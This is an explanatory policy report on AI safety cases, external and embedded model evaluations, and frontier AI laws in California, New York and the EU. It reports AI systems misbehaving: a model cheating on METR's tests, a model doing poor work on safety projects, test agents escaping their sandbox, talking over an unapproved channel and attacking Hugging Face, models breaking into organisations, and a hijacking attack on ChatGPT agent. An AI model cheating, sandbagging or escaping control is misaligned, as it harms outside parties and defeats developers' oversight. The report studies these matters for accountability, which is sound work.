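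Since April 2025, OpenAI has written two documents about dangerous models, as its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. A Capabilities Report assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report describes the protections and how the company verified them. Together they contain much of what a safety case for release would need.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed documentation for frontier reinforcement learning runs that would ideally amount to a safety case. It called a safety case an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability makes AI systems behave in ways that are hard to predict. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

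OpenAI's guidelines on alignment, containment and monitoring apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives some of the details. Developers should track how often a model recognises tests and set limits at which they stop the run. They should store records of agents' activity in a form that nobody can alter, so that investigators can trust them. The automated graders that reward a model should not see its written reasoning, because the model might learn to hide its intentions there.

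Anthropic commits to meeting its "strong argument" standard only in certain scenarios involving its competitors. But its Risk Reports must explain its reasoning, so the public can still read and criticise its argument.

None of the three specifies in advance how strong a safety case must be. A developer could therefore meet a requirement for one by submitting a weak case, unless someone with the power to reject it reads it carefully.

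### Who looks for the faults

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them want the system to go ahead. They look for evidence that it is safe and tend to stop when they have enough to complete the document. A conventional hazard analysis starts with the ways the system could cause harm, so it may find problems that an argument for safety would miss.

This has happened in an industry with far more experience of safety cases. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

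AI developers are at least as exposed to this problem. Whoever writes the case for continuing a training run usually works for a company that will lose money and time if the run stops. AI systems also have no long record of safe operation, so there is less evidence against which to check an optimistic case.

Others can check a company's safety claim once it is in writing. If the company says only that it considers a model safe, critics have little to examine. METR could criticise Anthropic's staff survey because Anthropic had used it to support a stated conclusion about automated research. A written list of doubts also makes it awkward to ignore one that later proves justified.

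The reply seems right, but it depends on a reader who has the time, the information and a reason to find faults. The Nimrod's safety case was flawed even though it was in writing. Developers can make faults more likely to be found by giving someone the job of attacking the case. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating "the case for risk", which at least directs some staff to look for evidence against the safety case.

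OpenAI's guidelines give the reviewers more power by recommending that any one of them be able to veto the run. Several senior managers would review each safety case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. But those managers presumably also answer for the success of their research, and all the reviewers work for the same company. An independent reviewer would add a different kind of check, as an identity check does when the other safeguards are classifiers.

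AI can help review long safety documents, and Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. A model may well catch errors and unsupported steps that people miss, but it is a poor judge of whether models like itself are hiding something. Anthropic recognises the wider problem and recommends that, if AI systems do much of the research behind a safety case and are good at deception, the analysis consider that they may have manipulated the key evidence.

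## Outside checks on developers' evaluations

People use "external evaluation" for four activities. Outsiders may test a model through an interface, review the developer's report on it, work inside the company, or grade the company's published framework. These activities need different kinds of access and catch different errors.

| Activity | What the outsiders need | Errors they can catch | Errors they would probably miss |
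|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The model, ideally before release, without refusals and with its reasoning visible | Abilities or misbehaviour that the developer's tests missed | Problems in training, monitoring or internal use |
| Reviewing a report | The unredacted report and the data behind it | Conclusions that the evidence doesn't support | Evidence that the developer left out or never collected |
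| Working inside the company | Training data, logs, code and staff | Claims that the company's own records contradict | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Grading a framework | The published text | Missing or vague commitments | Broken promises |

A company can truthfully say that outsiders evaluated its model even if they had access to it for only three days, as Apollo Research did with Astra, or only read the company's report.

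### Testing through an interface

In the oldest arrangement, a tester sends tasks to a model that runs on the developer's computers. METR's assessments, listed in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, go back to GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outside groups tested GPT-5 on long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory work, and cyberattacks.

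The quality of an outside test depends on what the developer provides. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version, the models' raw written reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's scaffold, and answers to a questionnaire. The raw reasoning is especially useful because a model's answer alone may not reveal that it cheated or suspected it was being tested.

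In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Readers can't tell what this review removed. But METR still reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR takes no payment for these assessments, though companies have given it access and tokens.

METR has also tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement. It did not need permission because the companies had already published the weights, but this also meant that any warning would have come too late to keep the models from the public.

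Government institutes also do this work, including AISI in the UK and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. In late 2024, AISI and CAISI's predecessor tested OpenAI's o1 during what NIST, the US standards agency, called a limited period of access. They gave OpenAI their findings before the public release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of a later model, o3, had received both early checkpoints and the final candidates. Such access helps with the common problem that a model may change after outsiders have tested it.

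One of CAISI's tests found a danger that a shorter test might have missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT agent. At first the testers thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

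These partnerships are voluntary, so a company can decline a test or offer less time than the testers want. Testers who do get access to a model still learn little about how it behaves when people use it for real work. AISI studied whether four models, including an unreleased version of Claude, would sabotage safety research, but its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* relied on simulated scenarios. OpenAI's researchers noticed Astra's poor work on safety projects because they were using it for their own projects.

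### When rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results on the same day. Both relaxed some of their models' safeguards to allow the tests.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas:

- **Conflicting instructions.** The Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.
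- **Jailbreaks.** They generally resisted less well than o3 and o4-mini.
- **Made-up facts.** They declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often but made up more.
- **Scheming.** Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering than when it didn't.

In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight. OpenAI said that its reasoning models did well and that the areas for improvement included flattery and cooperation with misuse.

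Comparisons between companies' models are less reliable than they look. In one test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI replayed to Claude conversations that people had found by searching for ones that defeated OpenAI's own models. Suppose two models have 100 weaknesses each and share only 20. Prompts built from the first model's weaknesses would defeat it every time but the second only 20 percent of the time, even though neither is safer. OpenAI warned against such direct comparisons. It also found that errors by its automated grader had made Claude look worse than o3 in one jailbreak test.

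The exchange was more useful for finding gaps in each company's tests. OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests included unfamiliar subjects, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". A rival has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them, but both companies may be more polite when each is about to publish findings on the other's models. Because the exchange covered only models that were already public, it could not have delayed their release.

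### Reviewing the developer's argument

A reviewer can find bad reasoning in a company's risk assessment without running any tests. Anthropic's policy includes rules for such reviews, which the company calls an experiment because no organisation has an established practice of doing them.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the public version omits too much. The Trust can also request a review at any other time, though that review may be private.

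Reviewers must know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead. Their organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The people doing the review and their superiors must have no financial interest in it either, and no close personal relationship with anyone who works there. Anthropic also rules out teams whose success depends entirely on AI companies continuing to hire them. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the Trust must approve them.

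Anthropic may remove material from the public version to comply with the law, protect intellectual property or privacy, or keep dangerous information from people who could misuse it, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. The reviewers see almost everything, since Anthropic may withhold only what it must to obey the law or preserve its legal rights. They comment publicly on the reasoning, the redactions, and whether any redacted material is important to their disagreements. They may not reveal confidential information, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

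These are good rules, but they have two weaknesses, one of which is timing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report before the board receives it. The reviewers get it up to a week after the board does, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their review could appear more than five weeks after the decision it concerns. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers a report, and may later require this.

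The other weakness is that Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable. Its determination of 10 November doesn't clearly settle this, because it concerned models that Anthropic expected to build. If the next Risk Report covers only models that Anthropic places below the threshold, the policy won't require a review, however much the company redacts.

Anthropic has nevertheless had reviews that these rules don't seem to have required, including METR's of the February and August reports. The problems METR found concerned what Anthropic had inferred from its evidence, so another test of the models might not have revealed them.

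About once a year, Anthropic will also commission a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time and went to enough employees, but would not judge whether the report's conclusions were right.

### Outsiders inside the company

Some claims can't be checked from a report or through an interface. For example, to check a company's claim that its monitors catch misbehaving agents, an outsider needs to see the monitors and the records of what they missed.

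METR tried a partial version of this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company shared its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved what METR could publish. The exercise assessed companies instead of single models, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically, regardless of model releases. That suits risks from internal use, which can arise months before a release.

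Anthropic let an outside tester work inside the company for three weeks. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, he had to imagine he was a malicious Claude and work out how it could run copies of itself without getting caught.

OpenAI hosted a similar pilot from 21 July to 11 August. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Both had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. The pilot was separate from the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

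The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in the systems that OpenAI used to monitor and restrict its own agents. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected safeguards in use, but the researchers had not verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the summary leaves out. METR and Redwood expected more openness in future.

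The pilot is still good evidence for embedded assessment, because two outsiders took only three weeks to find these vulnerabilities, which OpenAI had strong reasons to find itself.

### From the pledges to the agreements

In September 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give independent evaluators inside the company the same kind of access as its employees. On 12 September, Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it makes less sense for a finding that a company broke its own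 rules, because publishing that wouldn't help attackers.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The first two already had long experience of testing OpenAI's models. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that studies models' internal activity.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI will provide |
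|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, some researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what its tests and monitors missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
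| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks there from early December, and the two organisations intend to follow this with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

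Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although inside access may matter most for these models.

The rules for Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff are also strict. OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might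 tell Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if the logs show it. If Apollo can't see the logs and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

### Is this what Altman promised?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. She said employees help assessors find their blind spots. By comparison, OpenAI gives its own models access to Slack when it starts to use them internally.

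Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what investigators examine. In October, METR had said that independent experiments would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR is narrower than METR's proposal.

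Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made the same complaint. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised them access. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it fired the three over improper sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. He thinks the firings, justified or not, could make other staff more reluctant to speak to assessors.

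OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and OpenAI has a process for confirming things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. According to the Reuters report, AI companies worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals.

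That concern justifies screening assessors, giving them company devices and making them wait before they join a competitor. It is a weaker reason to choose which staff they may talk to, since assessors bound by a confidentiality agreement are no more likely to leak what one engineer tells them than what another does. The critics are right that OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised.

But the terms improve on the summer's pilot. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI a reason to grant its requests. It will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so that readers can compare them with those of other assessments. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety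 and Security Committee will receive Transluce's findings without redactions, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly.

The assessors' independence also varies. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing, equipment and workspace. Goodfire is working mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and he cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may still make models safer, but it is a poor substitute for an audit.

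A larger gap is that, as Mowshowitz points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Outsiders need inside access most for this kind of check. For example, only someone who can see the alert records can find out how often OpenAI's staff meet their 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, which would have come closer to answering such questions.

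Anthropic had given outsiders access before it made its own pledge. METR's tester had already spent his three weeks there, and METR's study of the pace of research began in August. But Anthropic's redactions made that study hard for other outsiders to check. Inside access lets an assessor reach a better conclusion. The public benefits only if the assessor can also explain that conclusion, or has earned enough trust for people to accept it without an explanation.

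### Grading the published framework

Anyone can grade a framework because its text is public. METR's comparison recorded only whether each element was present. The scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* imply a median of about 18 percent across twelve frameworks, and a framework combining the best parts of all twelve would score just over 50 percent.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety more broadly in its AI Safety Index. It also sends them a survey that asks, for example, whether outsiders tested a model before release, who they were and which risks they covered. The survey provides facts that a framework may not contain, but the companies report them about themselves. In its answer about o3, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British institutes. Readers can confirm some of this from the testers' own publications,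 but they can't confirm whether the testers had enough time or access.

A high grade for a framework is weak evidence that the developer will behave well. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks each contained all nine of METR's elements. Within two months Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but that autumn it delayed its next model although it did not have to. OpenAI's framework did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, but the company then paused more training than it had to. A grader who relied on the texts would have overestimated both companies in some months and underestimated them in others.

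Evidence from two companies is not enough to show whether grades predict conduct in general. Testing this would require scoring conduct separately, perhaps by counting how many checkable promises each company kept, and comparing those scores with the grades. But with only twelve companies, a correlation below about 0.58 would not be statistically significant by the usual standard. Companies with vague frameworks might also score better than they deserved, because they would have few checkable promises to break.

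The best reason to grade the texts anyway is that a precise promise makes a lapse easier to recognise, even if it may not make a company behave better. For example, outsiders could tell that Anthropic's tests were three days late in 2024 because its policy set a deadline rather than promising only "regular" testing.

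## Frameworks in law

Voluntary frameworks depend on developers keeping their word when doing so becomes expensive. Several governments have now written parts of these frameworks into law. How much this protects the public depends on which of three duties a law imposes:

- a duty to have a framework
- a duty to follow it
- a duty to be safe

Suppose a company's framework promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, but the test is so poor that it would miss almost any danger. The company would meet a duty to have a framework by publishing it, and a duty to follow the framework by running the test on every model. The poor test would itself be a breach only if the company also had a duty to be safe.

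A legal duty on developers to be safe is the hardest to enforce, because somebody has to decide how much safety is enough. American legislators have mostly required developers only to follow their safety frameworks, while the European Union has gone further.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have revenue above $500 million | The same | Signatories of the code whose models pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
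| Must they follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a commitment under the code |
| Must they be safe? | No | No | They must assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

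A developer with revenue of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first such law in the United States. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing critical harm.

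Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security of unreleased weights and risks from internal use. The developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. For example, it must explain how it defines its thresholds, but the law sets none and doesn't specify when a developer must withhold a model.

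A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could then withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part in them. It can do this in a system card. The law doesn't require outside testing, so a developer that used no outside testers could comply by disclosing that. Developers below the revenue limit don't need a framework, but they must still publish basic information about each model, report incidents and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

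Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This gives the state some information about models that the public can't see. But the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't check them.

The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

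- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

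Nobody is known to have been injured in the attack on Hugging Face, and it does not seem to have caused damage on that scale. It would therefore probably count only as deception of the developer. Even that could be disputed, because the law excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception, and the agents communicated through a channel that nobody had approved. Both facts favour counting the attack, but the state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A law meant to give early warning should not leave this much doubt about whether it covers the most serious known escape by AI agents.

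Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The grounds include a large developer's failure to follow its own framework.

### New York, Illinois and audits

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk says the governor had made her approval conditional on amendments that brought the law closer to California's. The original version would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version requires only that they follow their own frameworks. California also considered a duty to be safe before choosing a weaker requirement.

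Much of the New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's SB 53 word for word, but it is stricter in a few places. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. They must also report an incident within 72 hours of having enough information to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so they can't delay the report by prolonging an investigation. OpenAI noticed its agents' later activity on 19 July. If the attack had been reportable, OpenAI would have had until about 22 July under New York's rule and 3 August under California's.

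New York will also have an office dedicated to the law, within its Department of Financial Services and funded by the developers. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must renew it at least every two years. The statement covers ownership and contacts, not safety. A permanent office could still matter more than the larger fines, because its staff will have to read what developers submit.

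Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, and California also passed laws on AI auditing in 2026. The main weakness of requiring developers to follow a framework is that outsiders usually can't see whether they have, and audits could address this. But an auditor who checks compliance can only compare a company's conduct with its promises. If a framework promises "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor must either accept the company's judgment or make their own judgment about safety, which a compliance audit may not allow.

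### The European code

The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a duty to be safe. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these requirements. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

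The code's safety and security chapter sets stricter testing requirements than the American laws do. Signatories must assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must elicit as much of a model's ability as likely misusers could, and reduce the chance that the model deceives them by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Several voluntary frameworks do not commit developers to full elicitation.

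Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders test the model, unless it is similarly safe to or safer than one already assessed, or they searched early for qualified testers and found none. The second exception is understandable because there are few such testers, but it gives companies less reason to help more testers become qualified.

A signatory to the code may go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. The signatory writes its own criteria for this judgment, a weakness the code shares with the voluntary frameworks. The difference is that the European Commission can challenge the judgment. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict or withdraw the model from the European market, and impose fines. It can use these powers even if the provider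 kept the promises in its own framework.

The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is not legally binding. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit, Trump called the accord "morally binding". It may still have some legal effect, because a company could be sued for misleading people if it falsely claims in public to have an auditor.

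### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI responded to these laws with another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026. It serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it needs under the European code. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

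| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident |
| Dangers with thresholds or tiers | Biology and chemistry, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, loss of control (including self-improvement) |
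| Nuclear and radiological threats | Research category | Covered, but without tiers of their own |
| Manipulation | Dropped in April 2025 | Covered, but without defined tiers |
| Rule for the highest level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No separate rule |

The legal document covers smaller harms and more kinds of danger than the Preparedness Framework. Its highest tier for cyberattack is almost identical to the Preparedness Framework's Critical level. At that level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development, while the legal document requires only that OpenAI not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The legal document applies to models that OpenAI has released, but only "in some cases" to those it uses internally.

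On outside testing, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" expert input, but the European code normally requires outside testers. Anyone who read only OpenAI's document would therefore underestimate what the company has to do.

Anthropic also has a separate document for legal compliance, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and treats the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy.

There is a reasonable case for keeping OpenAI's Preparedness Framework separate from the document it writes to comply with the law. Laws define harm and coverage in ways that may not suit a company's research. Under its own framework, OpenAI can track a danger before legislators know about it and cover a model before its training compute reaches a legal threshold. If every sentence in the framework could lead to a fine, lawyers would probably remove the more ambitious ones. A separate compliance document also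 makes it easier for regulators to find what the law requires.

Having two documents makes OpenAI's legal duties clearer, but it weakens the company's overall commitment because some of its strongest promises are in the document it treats as voluntary. For example, if OpenAI kept developing a Critical model without specifying safeguards, it would break the Preparedness Framework but might not break the framework it wrote for California.

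It is uncertain whether a company can choose which document the law applies to. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. OpenAI's older document, the Preparedness Framework, seems to fit that definition, whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI also writes that this document and its legal document "together describe OpenAI's practices", and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who makes decisions. The attorney general could use this to argue that OpenAI must follow both. OpenAI could remove the doubt by listing in its legal document which Preparedness Framework promises it accepts as binding.

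### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims, each close to one of the duties described above.

California's unfair competition claim partly concerns whether OpenAI did what it said. The state's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and let agents access other organisations' systems without authorisation.

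The public nuisance claim rests on something closer to a duty to be safe, since it could succeed even if OpenAI had never promised anything. A public nuisance is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing puts anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk, and that the potential harm outweighs the testing's social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

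In the complaint's opening summary, the state relies on OpenAI's public assurances, its internal policies and the danger of its conduct. Neither the summary nor the caption mentions SB 53. SB 53 could still become relevant, since a breach of another law can count as an unlawful business practice.

OpenAI's legal framework shows why a claim based on SB 53 might be difficult. About six weeks before the attack, OpenAI stated in this published framework that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning models run in isolation with limits on outgoing connections. The state could argue that the escape proves OpenAI did not follow this. OpenAI could answer that it had a sandbox and the agents broke out of it. That might be a good defence under a duty to follow the framework, but under a duty to be safe, the main issue would be how good the sandbox was.

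The state is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. A defendant would owe $1 million for 400 violations, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. Orders about how OpenAI tests its models could affect the company far more than the penalties.

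The complaint states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, the state says it doesn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions.

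OpenAI said California's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company's spokesperson also pointed to its stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published, and said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general.

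The reply is partly persuasive, since Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests. But it doesn't rebut the claim about misleading statements, because other companies' failures wouldn't make OpenAI's assurances true. It is more relevant to the nuisance claim, where the court may consider whether better precautions were available. Even there, OpenAI has weakened its position by saying that its current monitoring would have caught the attack in time. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

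Four days before the state sued, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. The groups want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. For example, it quotes Anthropic's statement to investors that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

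### Does liability make developers promise less?

A company that can be punished for breaking a promise has a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises. For example, if a company's framework under SB 53 set a deadline for tests, missing it by even a day would be a violation. The law excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but not failures to follow the framework, so the easiest way for a company to avoid this problem is not to set a deadline.

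Some of the companies' behaviour fits this worry. OpenAI's legal framework requires less at the highest level than its voluntary one does. Anthropic replaced firm commitments with public goals less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. But Anthropic gave competition as its main reason, and two companies are too few to show that the law caused either choice.

A promise gives people little protection if the company will drop it as soon as it becomes expensive. If legal liability leads the company to write "we aim to" instead of "we will", readers at least learn how much they can rely on the commitment. The company must still address the subject, because SB 53 requires it to describe its approach to all ten topics. Customers, investors and staff may also still want firm promises.

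The worry is most justified where the law only requires companies to follow the frameworks they write themselves, as in California and New York. Legislators can reduce it by setting minimum requirements that a company can't avoid by writing a weaker framework, such as the European code's rules on elicitation and outside testers.

Liability for warnings may be a bigger problem than liability for promises. If plaintiffs can use a company's statements about catastrophic risk to seek a halt to its work, its lawyers will want it to publish fewer such statements. A rule against using honest risk disclosures this way would encourage companies to keep making them, but it would take away evidence a court might need to judge whether a company knowingly endangered the public. A narrower rule could protect the act of publishing a warning but let a court consider what the company did afterward.
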